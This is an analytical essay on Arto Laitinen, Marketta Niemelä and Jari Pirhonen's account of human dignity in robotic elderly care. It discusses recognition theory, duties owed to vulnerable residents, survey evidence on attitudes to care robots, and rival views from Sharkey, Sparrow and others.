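# Arto Laitinen on human dignity in robotic elderly care

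## The question, the authors and the theory of recognition

Care robots help look after people who are old, ill or disabled. They include lifting aids, robotic walking frames, video screens on wheels that let nurses talk to patients from a distance, and furry robotic animals that respond to stroking. Governments are interested in them because populations are ageing. In the European Union, people aged 65 and over made up 18.4 per cent of the population in 2013, and forecasters expect 28.4 per cent by 2060.

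The Finnish philosopher Arto Laitinen, the robotics researcher Marketta Niemelä and the gerontologist Jari Pirhonen ask whether robots support or threaten the human dignity of older people in care. Their fullest answer is in *Demands of Dignity in Robotic Care* (Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen 2019), and they sum it up as "it depends". A robot that helps someone to the bathroom may spare her from having to call a nurse, but it may also remove one of the few occasions in the day when another person touches her. Which effect is greater depends on how a care home uses the robot and, the authors expect, on the institutions and culture around it. They aimed to distinguish the ways a robot can help or harm so that others could investigate them, and did not try to measure the effects themselves.

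When the group presented its work in 2016, Laitinen was professor of social philosophy at the University of Tampere and vice director of Robots and the Future of Welfare Services, a multidisciplinary project funded by the Academy of Finland's Strategic Research Council. Niemelä was a senior scientist at VTT, the Technical Research Centre of Finland, where she ran projects on service robots. Pirhonen was a doctoral student working on the well-being of older people in long-term care. Many of the everyday cases in the later papers come from his fieldwork in Finnish care homes.

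The 2019 article began as a talk by Niemelä, Laitinen and Pirhonen (2015), *Social robots, elderly care and the need for recognition*, at a workshop on collective responsibility in Jyväskylä in December 2015. Aarhus University's programme, *Robophilosophy 2016 / TRANSOR 2016* (2016), lists a second talk on 17 October 2016, in an ethics session at a large humanities conference on social robots in Aarhus. This talk appeared in the proceedings as a nine-page paper by Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen (2016), *Social robotics, elderly care, and human dignity*. The 2016 paper started from theories of recognition, whereas earlier studies had often used theories of human capabilities, that is, of what people are able to do and be. The 2019 article, four times as long, kept that starting point and built a larger scheme on it. The scheme includes a distinction, which the article credits to the 2016 paper,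 between the dignity nobody can lose and the degree to which a life realises it.

### What the public thinks of care robots

Laitinen and colleagues wrote in 2016 that attitudes to robots in elderly care are "systematically sceptical", and that people mainly worry that a robot will deprive older people of human contact. The European Union's Eurobarometer polls support this for that period. Niemelä, Määttä and Ylikauppila (2016) report in *Expectations and experiences of adopting robots in elderly care in Finland* that 51 per cent of Europeans in the 2015 poll were not comfortable with a robot providing services or companionship to elderly or infirm people. Finns gave much the same answer, even though 73 per cent of them viewed robots in general positively, compared with 64 per cent of all Europeans. The 2019 article cites the next poll, from 2017, in which 45 per cent of EU citizens felt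 at least moderately comfortable with such a robot and 61 per cent were positive about robots and artificial intelligence in general.

People are much less favourable to robots in care than in other uses. Laitinen and colleagues suggest that this is because they picture a humanoid machine doing a nurse's whole job, only less well. If so, people should be more favourable when asked about a particular task, and there is a fair amount of evidence that they are. Niemelä and colleagues cite a 2008 survey in which only 22 per cent of 240 respondents wanted a robot to take care of them in old age. They also cite a 2005 survey of 2,000 people, 83 per cent of whom would accept a robot's help in regaining their independence if they became old or disabled.

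Newer figures mostly show the same pattern. In *Do the elderly prefer robotic care?*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) quotes the abstract of a survey of 4,314 Japanese people aged 55 to 75, who chose between two otherwise identical nursing homes. In one, humans provided all the care. In the other, robots and information technology provided a substantial share of the care in a single domain (communication, monitoring or help with moving about), and humans did the rest. According to the abstract, 65 per cent preferred the home with robots, and respondents would pay on average 8 per cent above the usual fee for it. Acceptance was highest for mobility and lowest for communication. *People want robots in warehouses and factories, not hospitals or schools* (2026), a press release from the robot maker Hexagon, reports a cruder version of the same contrast, with 68 per cent of adults preferring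 a robot for heavy lifting and 12 per cent choosing one for caregiving.

The exception is a British survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). In late 2024, researchers questioned 3,513 UK residents about topics including robots that carry out physical tasks in hospitals and nursing homes. Although the question was not about companion robots, 82 per cent worried that people would miss out on human interaction, compared with 59 per cent who thought the technology unsafe and 53 per cent who feared job cuts. Overall, 55 per cent saw a benefit and 58 per cent were concerned. The balance of benefit over concern had slipped to just below zero since the 2022/23 survey, but the institute warns that the two samples differ, so the drop is only suggestive. People on low incomes were less likely to see a benefit, at 48 per cent.

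"Systematically sceptical" is therefore too strong as a description of older people everywhere in 2026, but probably about right for what worries Europeans. None of these surveys was of care-home residents, though, and caregivers see the tasks differently from the public. The ten Finnish caregivers whom Niemelä and colleagues interviewed were mostly interested in social robots but did not trust robots to lift residents, because they doubted that a machine would notice pain or fear. They also had reservations about robots that fetch and carry, because a caregiver who puts clean clothes in a resident's closet also keeps her company and can see how she is.

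### Three kinds of robotic care

That last point is why Laitinen and colleagues sort robotic care by who deals with the older person, and not only by task. They distinguish three kinds. In robot-based care, the robot itself interacts with the older person, as a home assistant robot does. In robot-assisted care, it supports a human caregiver. It may be close to the older person, as when a nurse uses a lifting robot, or it may work out of sight, cleaning floors or making deliveries. In teleoperated care, a human caregiver acts through the robot from elsewhere. They place this kind between the other two and examine it separately because a person is in charge of the encounter but not in the room.

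The popular fear is about robot-based care and applies much less to a nurse using a hoist. A 2015 letter to *Helsingin Sanomat*, Finland's largest daily newspaper, expressed it under the headline "Robots can't love".

Care homes use Paro, a robot in the form of a baby seal, with people who have dementia. A nurse hands it to a resident, who strokes it and talks to it. Because the seal interacts with the resident directly, this is robot-based care by the definition, and the 2019 article does class recreation robots in therapy that way, adding that a caregiver may assist. But the caregivers whom Niemelä and colleagues interviewed in three Finnish dementia homes described much more than assisting. A caregiver has to judge whether Paro suits this resident at this stage of the illness, watch how she responds, and be willing to play along if she believes the animal is alive. Not every caregiver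 can or wants to do that. On their account, the session looks like robot-assisted care, in which the nurse does the caring and uses the seal as a tool. If the same seal is left in the lap of a resident whom nobody visits, it is robot-based care of the most worrying sort.

Zora, a small humanoid that leads chair exercises and word games, is even harder to classify. It needs two members of staff, one to control it and one to be there for the residents. Since the robot also interacts with the group, the session has elements of all three kinds.

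These cases show that the division classifies occasions of care rather than machines, though they don't refute it. It also combines two things that can vary separately: whether the robot interacts directly with the older person, and whether a human caregiver is present. Both are true in a Paro session. For the worry about lost human contact, the caregiver's presence matters more than anything the robot does, so it would be clearer to ask directly whether a caregiver is present than to infer it from the label "robot-based".

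### What recognition means

The authors argue that a caregiver's presence supplies recognition, which a machine might not. To recognise someone, in this sense, is to regard and treat them as a person, with the respect, esteem or care that this calls for. The authors draw on the German philosopher Axel Honneth, who holds that people become persons by learning to see themselves through the eyes of others who approve of them. On this view, a person's relation to herself depends on recognition, and Laitinen and Pirhonen (2018), in *Ten forms of recognition and misrecognition in long-term care for older people*, argue that this dependence continues after youth. Philosophers of recognition had written about children, working adults and disability, but had largely passed over old age.

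Honneth distinguishes three forms of recognition. One is respect, which is owed equally to everyone as a person and sustains self-respect. Among other things, it requires that people have a say in how their own day goes. Staff can deny residents that say without being cruel. Laitinen and Pirhonen describe a home where the nurses wake the residents soon after seven because the morning shift begins then, although the residents are retired and will probably have nothing to do all day.

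People receive esteem, by contrast, for what is particular to them, such as their talents, achievements and contributions, and it sustains their self-esteem. During fieldwork, Pirhonen came across a former florist in sheltered housing who looked after every plant there, indoors and out. This saved the staff work, gave her something worthwhile to do and earned her gratitude for her professional skill.

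Love or care, the remaining form, is concern for a particular, irreplaceable individual with needs. It sustains basic self-confidence. Hospital staff sometimes say that "number two in three" needs washing, meaning the patient in the second bed of room three. Laitinen and Pirhonen see why this is convenient in a hospital but call it inexcusable in a care home, where people live. The person in that bed will presumably be washed, so her need is met, but she gets no sign that it matters who she is. They ask staff for enough genuine concern that residents do not feel they are a mere burden, not for the love a family would give.

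These cases illustrate a theory. They come from Finland, and they are no guide to how common such treatment is.

The theory is difficult to apply to care homes because recognition is usually thought of as mutual. On a strict reading, it succeeds only if the recipient understands that the other person is recognising her, regards that person as competent to do so, and values the recognition. Cognitive impairment is the most common reason for moving into a Finnish sheltered home, so the strict reading would exclude most residents. Laitinen and Pirhonen therefore accept a broader reading for such cases, on which recognition is adequate when somebody responds to what the other person is and treats her accordingly, whether or not she can return it. This relaxes the requirements only for the resident, not for whoever recognises her, so it leaves open whether a robot could give recognition.

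### From three needs to three aspects of a person

In the 2016 paper, Laitinen and colleagues adopted Honneth's forms of recognition almost unchanged, as needs for respect as a person, esteem as a contributor to the common good, and love. By 2019 they instead listed three aspects of a person to which care must respond: people are vulnerable and have needs, they are agents who act for themselves, and they are subjects who think, feel and have their own experiences. The authors do not claim that the list is complete, and they treat fairness as a concern that applies to all three aspects.

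The new list does not match the old one item by item. Respect is no longer a separate item, because Laitinen and colleagues ask for respect for both a person's agency and her inner life, and describe all three aspects as targets of respect for human dignity. Esteem falls under agency, where they write of a deep need to contribute to the common good and to be valued for it. Love is divided between the other two aspects, with care for someone's needs under vulnerability and the need for recognition as a unique and irreplaceable individual under subjectivity. The resident in bed two shows why one might want to separate these, since she gets the care without the recognition.

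The change makes the scheme easier to apply to machines. Respect, esteem and love are attitudes, and a walking frame has none, so the 2016 list hardly applies to it except through the people around it. Needs, agency and subjectivity are features of the older person that a walking frame, a shift timetable or a nurse can each serve well or badly.

The 2019 scheme also makes it harder to see the difference between being able to water the plants and being thanked for it. It places the florist's case under agency, along with mobility aids and the right to make one's own decisions. A robot that carried the watering can would help her water the plants, but the gratitude would still have to come from the people she lives among.

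## Dignity as a claim and as something realised in practice

People use the word "dignity" in two ways that seem to contradict each other. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights describes dignity as inherent in every human being, which implies that nobody can take it away. Yet people also say that someone can lose their dignity in a prison camp or a bad nursing home.

Laitinen and colleagues separate two aspects of dignity. The first is a high and equal moral standing, which gives everyone a claim to respect and support. Slaves keep this standing however badly their owners treat them, and mass murderers keep it despite what they have done. The second is how fully a life realises that claim, which can vary in a person's own conduct and attitudes, in how other people treat her, and in her living conditions, including institutions, culture, money and housing. When someone "loses her dignity",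 her life realises the claim less fully, but she still has the claim and therefore grounds for complaint.

The robotics researcher Amanda Sharkey (2014), in *Robots and Human Dignity*, mentions the British case of Elaine McDonald, a former ballerina who had had a stroke and lost her appeal against a decision to deny her a night-time carer. McDonald said that dignity, to her, meant going to bed knowing that she would have help to reach the toilet. On the two-aspect account, the decision could not reduce her claim to dignity, but it meant that her living conditions met that claim less well.

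The philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt, whom Sharkey discusses, had drawn a similar distinction between the dignity of every human being and three kinds that vary: dignity of merit, of moral stature and of identity. These are more or less separate. Laitinen and colleagues instead measure the variable aspect against the fixed one, by asking how fully a life meets the demands that follow from the person's standing. This works for treatment and living conditions, but less well for a person's own conduct. They give the example of people who keep their dignity in the face of death. Such people are admirable, but a dying man who screams has not failed to meet any demand.

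### Violation and neglect

The demands are duties for anyone capable of having duties. Laitinen and colleagues give one negative and one positive duty for each of the three aspects of a person.

| Aspect of the person | Negative duty | Positive duty |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Not to harm her | To take due care of her needs and protect her |
| Agency | Not to block her from acting for herself | To aid and support her in acting for herself |
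| Subjectivity | Not to block her thinking and inner life | To support her as someone who thinks and has experiences |

A breach of a negative duty is a violation of dignity, and a breach of a positive duty is neglect. Staff can commit both within a few minutes. In 2012 the BBC broadcast footage from a camera that a woman had hidden in the care home of her mother, who had Alzheimer's disease and arthritis. As Sharkey recounts, carers slapped the mother and pulled her about roughly, which violated her dignity, and washed her without speaking to her, which was neglect.

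A carer can't fulfil a positive duty to someone by doing nothing, even though that is the easiest way to avoid acts that violate her dignity, such as slapping her. Because people depend on each other for company as well as food, Laitinen and colleagues conclude that merely leaving someone alone is typically an affront to her dignity.

The word "typically" matters because a resident may want a quiet afternoon. Mihailov and Wangmo (2025), in *Does Humanness Matter?*, object to treating every reduction in human contact as emotional neglect. They argue that people need a certain amount of contact, and that a reduction is acceptable if it does not take someone below that amount. They add that critics of care robots have not clearly defined where this threshold lies. Laitinen and colleagues partly agree, allowing that a lack of company during care matters less to someone who has plenty of it at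 other times. Judging whether a robot's arrival amounts to neglect therefore requires looking at the resident's contact with people over the whole week.

### Robots, clocks and falling trees

Only moral agents can have duties, and a lifting robot is probably not a moral agent. Laitinen and colleagues leave open whether any robot could be one, but they argue that things without duties can still fall short of a standard. A clock ought to show the right time, and a chair ought not to collapse when someone sits on it. Philosophers such as Wilfrid Sellars call these ought-to-be norms, as opposed to norms about what someone ought to do.

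Norms about how a thing ought to be give people duties. The clockmaker ought to make clocks that work, the seller ought to warn customers about an unreliable one, and friends who have arranged to meet ought to tell each other if their clocks are unreliable. Similarly, a care robot ought to be such that it does not harm people or block their agency or thinking, and helps with their needs, agency and thinking. Engineers, sellers, users, maintenance staff and legislators therefore have corresponding duties.

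Laitinen and colleagues write that a robot can violate the claims of dignity, in the sense that it is an artefact that ought to have worked differently and has caused a harm that would have breached a duty if a moral agent had done the same. A falling tree may injure a person as badly as a robot that drops her, but it would be odd to say that the tree failed to respect her. Unless the robot is a moral agent, its makers, sellers, owners, trainers and users share the responsibility with legislators, and even with the voters who chose them. Laitinen and colleagues do not divide the responsibility further, and call this a practical challenge for society.

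A sceptic could say that the norm adds nothing to people's duties, and that "the robot ought not to drop her" is shorthand for a list of things that engineers, nurses and regulators ought to do. The tree example supports the sceptic. If the tree stands in the care home's garden, a gardener ought to have checked it for rot, and it seems less odd to say that the tree ought to have been sound. Whether such a claim makes sense seems to depend on whether somebody could have put the thing right, whether or not it is an artefact, and that leads back to people's duties.

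But the sceptic's list depends on the norm. An engineer cannot have a duty to build a good lifting robot without some standard for how it should handle the person it lifts. The robot can also fall short of that standard when everyone has done their duty. Suppose it bruises a resident because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found. Nobody is to blame, but the robot is still not as it ought to be, and the home has a reason to stop using it before anyone has worked out who, if anyone, was responsible.

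The norms are less convincing when they require positive support. A device ought to do what it is for, as a clock ought to tell the time. A floor-cleaning robot is not for company, so there is nothing wrong with one that cleans in silence. If the home then dismisses the cleaner who used to chat with the residents, the fault is in the arrangement, not in the robot. Laitinen and colleagues come close to this view when they warn that introducing robots may lead to the neglect of things that people or simpler technology could have supported.

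### Moving a resident from bed to chair

Laitinen and colleagues set all this out in a grid whose columns are vulnerability, agency and subjectivity. The rows cover the person's own actions, care by a robot alone, care by a human with a robot, teleoperated care and the background conditions of life. Most cells contain a possible support, a possible violation and a possible neglect of dignity. The bottom row contains mainly questions, such as whether smarter technology will "dumb us down".

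Moving a resident from her bed to a chair can illustrate the different kinds of care, though Laitinen and his co-authors do not follow a single task through them. Sharkey describes RIBA, a large Japanese robot with a teddy bear's face that can pick a person up and carry her from a bed to a wheelchair.

| Who moves her | Support | Violation | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot alone | She gets up when she likes, without waiting for staff | The robot injures her, or lifts her after she has said no | Nobody speaks to her or touches her |
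| A nurse with a lifting robot | The robot takes the weight, so the nurse can attend to how she feels | The nurse frightens or hurts her with the machine, or handles her like a load | The nurse watches the controls instead of her |
| A remote operator | Help comes at night when no nurse is nearby, and she can talk to the person giving it | The operator hurts her from a distance or overrides her wishes | The operator cannot smell that the bed is wet |

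The violations are similar in all three cases, and better engineering and training would make them all rarer. The neglect differs more. Laitinen and colleagues write that a robot alone "cannot" provide human contact, whereas a nurse with a robot "sometimes may not". Improving the robot's lifting arms would not enable it to provide human contact, though a visitor after breakfast might make up for the lack.

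The grid has no row for a nurse who lifts without a robot. This omission matters because the carers in the BBC footage treated a woman roughly without using a machine. The grid is useful for finding out what could go wrong with a lifting robot, but not for deciding whether that would be worse than what happens now. Laitinen and his co-authors do make this comparison elsewhere in the article, where they point out that loneliness is already a serious problem in assisted living.

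### What the resident can do once she is up

Sharkey starts instead from what people are able to do and be, using the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the first has the option of eating, which is what matters in this approach. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, emotions, affiliation with others, play and living in relation to nature, and holds that a life worthy of human dignity requires a threshold level of each.

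For the resident in the chair, this account draws attention to what happens after the lift. If the chair has wheels, she may be able to get to a concert, the garden or a friend's room, so one new capability leads to several others. The grid has a place for increased physical capability, but it doesn't prompt anyone to ask what else that capability makes possible. Sharkey also counts the capabilities of carers, who no longer have to do the heavy lifting. Two dangers come under affiliation. A robot that moves people as though they were objects may humiliate them, and widespread use of such robots may leave them with fewer human encounters.

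The approach also includes a warning that people in restricted circumstances often adjust their preferences to what they think they can get. A resident who says she is happy for a robot to do everything may have stopped expecting anyone to come. The grid has no safeguard against relying on such adjusted preferences.

Sharkey acknowledges that the capability approach has weaknesses. Privacy is not on Nussbaum's list, although reports on dignity in care always seem to mention it. The approach gives little weight to how humiliation feels. It also predates the possibility of machines replacing carers, so it does not distinguish between real and simulated care. Nussbaum has generally refused to let one capability make up for another, but a family may have to accept such a trade. A robot that stops a man with dementia from leaving the house at night restricts his movement, but may let him go on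 living at home.

The philosopher Suzy Killmister (2022), in *Supplementing the capabilities approach*, questions whether the approach can fully explain what is wrong with degrading care. If a carer mocks a woman too ill to follow what he says, her capabilities may be unchanged. Laitinen and colleagues do somewhat better, since they list objectification among the violations. But their negative duties are all about harming or blocking, so it isn't obvious which of them the mockery would breach.

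### Tasks people would rather do alone

Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021) treat privacy as central in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*. They use "social dignity" to mean a person's perceived dignity, which changes with her experiences of other people. It consists of dignity-of-self, which is roughly self-respect, and dignity-in-relation, which is the respect others convey to her.

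Laitinen and his co-authors argue that adults normally use the toilet, shower and dress alone, partly to keep their dignity. When someone needs help with these things, the helper's presence can itself infringe their dignity, however kind the helper is. A robot intrudes less because it is a tool. Since people don't do these things for company, a robot that takes them over does not replace a human relationship. Human carers should mostly keep handling meals, hair care and medical examinations.

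For Felber and colleagues, human contact is sometimes the problem. On their view, a machine might have served Elaine McDonald better than the night carer she asked for. Neither of the other accounts makes much of this. Laitinen and colleagues do say that a robot might let people use the bathroom by themselves, but in their grid human contact is nearly always the good that a robot might take away.

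The argument is weak where it claims that no relationship is lost. That is true of people who have always washed alone, but for someone who has needed help for years, washing may be most of the human contact she has left. Felber and colleagues concede that a robot would then isolate her further. They also want users to be able to start and stop the robot at any time, which many people with dementia could not do. When they wrote, no robot could take a frail person to the toilet, clean her and put her back to bed on its own.

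They claim that social dignity gives clearer guidance than capabilities do, and illustrate this with Anna, who buys her grandmother a humanoid robot called Pepper and then visits less often. They say the capability approach yields no clear verdict on this case. They conclude that the robot is good for the grandmother's dignity because it helps to maintain the relationship, but the example leaves it unclear whether the robot does help.

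Whether people want robots for intimate tasks is partly an empirical question. *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* (2023) reports that participants in earlier studies were unenthusiastic about robots for tasks involving physical contact. In *Comparison of assistance preferences of older adults with different functional dependence levels*, Lee, Yeung and colleagues (2024) found that preferences varied with how dependent people were. They asked 385 people aged 65 or over in Hong Kong to imagine a robot that worked as well as a human, and to rate tasks from 1 (only a human) to 5 (only a robot). For bathing, people who could look after themselves gave an average of 1.86, while partially dependent people gave 3.37 and dependent people 3.56, so both of these groups leaned towards a robot. All three groups preferred a human for feeding, with averages between 2.3 and 2.5. This seems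 to support Felber and colleagues, who draw the same line between washing and meals.

The explanation may have little to do with privacy, however. Lee and colleagues suspect that the dependent respondents chose a robot because they did not have enough people to help them. If so, their choice is the kind of adjusted preference Sharkey warns about. Lee and colleagues also suggest that some older people would feel ashamed to rely on a robot for personal care, whereas Felber and colleagues expect the opposite. People who need help with bathing may also know something about it that the others don't. The survey did not ask for reasons, and its list of tasks did not include using the toilet.

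Interviews in Switzerland give a better idea of people's motives. Mihailov and Wangmo report that one older woman would rather have a robot bathe her than her various caregivers, because she is uncomfortable with so many people seeing her undressed. A robot would solve this, but so might sending the same nurse every time. *Informing existing technology acceptance models* (2024) also reports that some older people and caregivers thought a robot's help with hygiene would be less shameful, but it draws on the same Swiss project and so isn't independent confirmation. The interviews show that some people have this preference and can have a good reason for it, which is enough reason for a home to ask residents what they prefer.

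### Why the basis of equal dignity matters in dementia

There is little use in asking someone who can no longer answer, and social dignity is hard to apply to a person who no longer notices a slight. Felber and colleagues reply that someone with dementia has the same dignity as any other adult. That is true of the dignity nobody can lose, but they had put that kind aside in favour of a dignity that varies.

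Laitinen and colleagues explicitly take the equal dignity of all people as an established starting point. In a note, they list rival views of its basis. Christians hold that God made human beings in his own image. Others point to capacities such as self-consciousness and responsiveness to reasons. Aristotelians appeal to the human form of life, which a person shares even if she has lost some of the abilities that usually go with it.

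Laitinen and his co-authors write that people have dignity "merely because they are humans or persons". The difference between the two doesn't matter in most care settings, but it could in the last stages of dementia, when someone might be human without counting as a person. On standard Kantian accounts, as the philosopher Paul Formosa (2022) explains in *Care for well-being or respect for dignity?*, dignity rests on the capacity for rational self-government, so people with very advanced dementia may lack dignity. If dignity rests on membership of the human species, they all have it, but defenders of this view have to explain why species should matter morally.

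Sharkey thought that Nussbaum avoided the problem by requiring only human birth and minimal agency. Formosa is less sure, because Nussbaum also gives weight to active striving, which people with advanced dementia may have lost. Hojjat Soofi (2022), in *What moral work can Nussbaum's account of human dignity do*, modifies the account to include a model of flourishing for people with dementia. Matthews (2022) replies in *Dignity and exclusion* that someone could lack every capacity on any such list, since dementia sometimes ends in a permanent vegetative state.

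Formosa suggests that in such cases carers might aim at well-being instead of respect for dignity. They could then justifiably lie to a widow who keeps forgetting that her husband is dead, which Formosa thinks would be wrongly paternalistic if respect for her dignity came first. Letting her believe that a robotic seal is alive would presumably also be easier to justify.

Matthews prefers an idea from the philosopher Michael Rosen. People believe they must treat a corpse with respect, although nothing can benefit the dead, and Rosen's explanation is that we undermine the humanity in ourselves if we don't. Such a duty would protect every resident, whatever she had lost. The drawback for Laitinen and colleagues is that the duty would no longer be based on a claim the resident has. They would then need another source for the norms they apply to robots, which have no humanity to undermine.

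## Needs, care and whether a robot can recognise a person

Whatever a resident's dignity rests on, she has needs, and Laitinen and colleagues distinguish two things she needs from others. They must take care of her, for example by washing her, feeding her and giving her medicine. They must also care about her, so that it matters to somebody how she is. Advanced robots could conceivably do many of the tasks involved in taking care of her. The authors argue that this would not be enough:

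1. People need others to care about them, as well as to take care of them.
2. Caring about someone requires empathy, the skill of putting oneself in her position.
3. Robots lack empathy, and will lack it for the foreseeable future.
4. So if only robots look after someone, one of her deep needs goes unmet.
5. Failing to meet such a need breaches a positive duty, so robot-based care on its own is neglect.

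They conclude that robot-based care is acceptable only in combination with human nurses who have more time to spend with people.

Laitinen and colleagues cite Patricia Benner's list of seven moral skills and sources of nursing to show what a robot would need to replace a nurse. Good nurses meet each older person as a particular individual. They notice when a moral principle is at stake, and know how to act well and in good time in the situation. They can justify their decisions and learn from them. They understand what nursing is for, and belong to a community of practitioners in which character develops. Finally, they can love themselves and their neighbour, and be loved. Laitinen and colleagues think it extremely unlikely, perhaps impossible, that anyone could program all this into a robot.

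The list supports the argument less than it seems to. Some items on it seem less out of reach for machines than they did in 2019, since language models now discuss moral problems and give reasons for their answers. More importantly, Benner describes an excellent nurse, and a nurse can fall far short of excellence without neglecting anyone. A home isn't neglecting its residents just because the night nurse is bad at explaining decisions. The argument depends instead on the premises about caring and empathy.

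### Single tasks and a person's whole care

Laitinen and colleagues make a concession about people who have plenty of company at other times, so "on its own" must refer to a person's whole care. Letting a robot take a woman's temperature doesn't neglect her if her sister visits every afternoon. If robots do everything for her and no one ever visits, the conclusion holds, but hardly anyone proposes that. The difficult cases lie in between. For example, a home might introduce ten robots that each save a nurse a few minutes and do no harm individually, but that together remove most of a resident's company.

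The concession also changes the subject slightly, from people who care about her to social contact. A resident can spend all day among people who would hardly notice if someone else took her place, while another may have a single friend who phones on Sundays and worries about her all week. Counting hours of contact would miss this difference.

Timing matters too. If a machine lifts a woman at night and she is frightened, she needs someone's concern then, and her sister's visit the next day comes too late. So the argument does apply to single tasks in which the resident is likely to be in pain or afraid.

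### Empathy and concern

If empathy is a skill, machines may acquire it, or something that serves the same purpose. In *The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"*, the philosopher Kreitmair (2025) describes a study in which medical professionals rated answers by doctors and a chatbot to 195 medical questions from Reddit, without knowing which were which. They rated the chatbot's answers as better and significantly more empathetic. The company Hippocratic AI reports that nurses and physicians rated Linda, its chatbot for patients with heart failure, above human nurses at caring about patients. That survey is much weaker evidence, because the respondents had apparently only watched a demonstration.

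Kreitmair denies that chatbots have either affective empathy, which means sharing another person's emotions, or cognitive empathy, which means taking her perspective. On Kreitmair's view, both require consciousness, which chatbots lack. "Empathy" can also mean the ability to work out how someone feels and respond suitably, by whatever means, and machines are getting better at this.

The argument does not need to settle this, because it depends on concern for people, not skill at imagining how they feel. A fraudster who telephones pensioners may be very good at imagining their feelings without caring about them, while a shy husband may be bad at it and still care deeply about his wife. Laitinen and colleagues give a better premise elsewhere in the article, when they say that robots are unable to care about people "or about anything". Kreitmair says the same of Linda, which does not care whether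 a patient lives or dies.

Concern for someone also differs from being good for them. Laitinen (2021) points out in *On the Ambivalence of Recognition* that promoting friendships in the world is a very different goal from being someone's friend. Similarly, a robot might reliably improve a resident's life without caring about her.

If the argument rests on concern instead of empathy, improvements in robots' social skills don't weaken it. It then depends on the claim that nothing matters to a robot, which is a safe enough assumption about the robotic seals and lifting machines now in care homes. Kreitmair acknowledges that some people think AI will become conscious or already is, but finds this implausible.

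The first premise is more open to objection. Laitinen and colleagues describe the need as one "to experience being emotionally cared about". If a person needs only the experience, a convincing machine could provide it. They therefore have to say that the person needs to actually be cared about.

In *Robots in aged care*, the philosopher Sparrow (2015) defends that stronger claim with a story about a windowless nursing home between two factories. Beds turn and lift the residents, wheelchairs drive them to automatic showers, and robot companions chat with them all day. The building is full of laughter, and Sparrow asks the reader to imagine being the first outsider to enter it in five years. Sparrow grants that the residents might be happier than in a present-day home with stressed and sometimes rude staff, but still calls the place a dystopia. A person on a permanent morphine drip may be ecstatic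 without her life going well, so Sparrow concludes that welfare must involve more than happiness. For Sparrow, it includes recognition and respect, which only relationships between human beings can provide.

The morphine example shows that happiness is not everything, but it does not show that recognition is the missing element, because the drugged patient has lost almost everything else as well. Sparrow's residents, by contrast, talk, joke and in some cases steer their own wheelchairs. Sparrow also holds that someone with severe dementia is better off with human relationships even if she is unaware of them. This rests on a common intuition. Most people would want their mother's nurse to care about her and not just pretend to convincingly, even if their mother could not tell. It is much less clear how much pain or fear it would be right to accept to secure that care.

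### The woman with the robot seal

*Robots and Human Dignity* opens with an old woman sitting alone in sheltered housing, stroking a robot seal. Nobody has visited for days. A humanoid robot brings a tray, tries to talk about the weather and tells her to eat up. She sighs and obeys, then goes back to the seal and tells it, "At least you give my life some meaning."

Of the two robots in the scene, only the one that brings the tray might be replacing a human visit, since somebody might have to come if it weren't there. Taking away the seal would leave her just as alone, with nothing to stroke.

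Laitinen and colleagues give the usual reply that developers intend robots to relieve caregivers, not to replace human contact. They add that present care may be worse than the scene, because a real resident may have no seal and see only a busy nurse hurrying in with the tray. As another example of impersonal human care, Sharkey mentions a man with dementia who had 106 different carers in the year before he died. But she also cites an official English report for 2012/13, which found that people received respectful care that met their needs in around 90 per cent of cases, so it would be wrong to compare robots only with human care at its worst.

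Whether a seal makes people less lonely is an empirical question. Laitinen and colleagues cite a 2015 review of assistive technologies for older people by Khosravi and Ghapanchi, who found only remote health services for chronic illness clearly effective. In 2016 Khosravi, Rezvani and Wiewiora found robots somewhat effective, particularly against loneliness. In 2019 Pu and colleagues concluded that social robots seemed to reduce agitation and anxiety, among other benefits, but warned that high-quality studies were rare. Krick and colleagues, who reviewed the field that year, gave the same warning.

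The 2016 finding is hard to interpret because the robots in that review included a telepresence robot and a walking aid as well as the robot seal Paro and the robot dog Aibo. A telepresence robot connects people with other people, and a walking aid can help someone get to them. Even Paro may work partly in this way, since it seems to encourage people with dementia to interact with caregivers and other residents. Less loneliness would then be a reason to use robots to bring people together, but not to think that a robot can replace a visitor. Trials would need to record human contact as well as loneliness to separate the effect of the robot's company from the effect of more contact with people. None of these reviews covers companions built on large language models, which, unlike Paro, can hold a conversation.

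Sparrow doubts the assurance that robots will only help staff rather than replace them. Care homes will adopt robots when the robots do a task more cheaply than a person, which raises the question of what happens to the savings. In Australia, Sparrow writes, for-profit providers have a record of cutting services to the legal minimum. Charities and public homes have to compete with them, while governments squeeze welfare budgets and an ageing population shrinks the tax base. The usual case for care robots is that there will soon be too few workers for too many old people, but robots can't solve that problem without replacing some human labour.

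This is a strong objection to relying on developers' good intentions, but it is a prediction based on incentives, not a finding about homes that have bought robots. The one target Sparrow quotes is modest. It comes from an author of an Australian industry paper, who said technology might reduce the number of staff needed by perhaps 5 per cent. In a home that cannot fill its vacancies, a robot may also not replace anyone. Sparrow would answer that governments could spend the money on better wages instead.

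Both sides could accept a rule that care homes introducing robots must not cut their hours of human care. Laitinen and colleagues consider robot care acceptable only if nurses have more time, and nothing in their account makes that likely without such a rule.

### Whether a robot can recognise anyone

Sparrow assumes that only people can recognise people. Laitinen (2010), in *On the Scope of 'Recognition'*, traces the strict and broad conceptions of recognition to two conflicting ideas. The strict conception is based on the idea that another's view of me counts as recognition only if I also recognise them as a recogniser. The broad conception is based on the idea that people want to be treated adequately in light of what matters about them.

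The broad conception does not require a resident with dementia to recognise the nurse back, although she may sense the nurse's attitude. Laitinen and Pirhonen have seen a nurse's haste make people with memory disorders anxious. The nurse still has to take the resident to have certain features, such as being in pain, and treat her accordingly. A robot that stops when she winces treats her accordingly, but it is doubtful that it takes her to be in pain, since Laitinen and Pirhonen describe recognition as a state in which the recogniser's mind is directed towards someone.

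Elsewhere, Laitinen counts both human persons and groups as recognisers. A care home has no consciousness of its own, but its rules and habits can show regard for its residents. This suggests that a robot could play a part in recognition without being a recogniser, as one of the means staff use to treat a resident as she ought to be treated.

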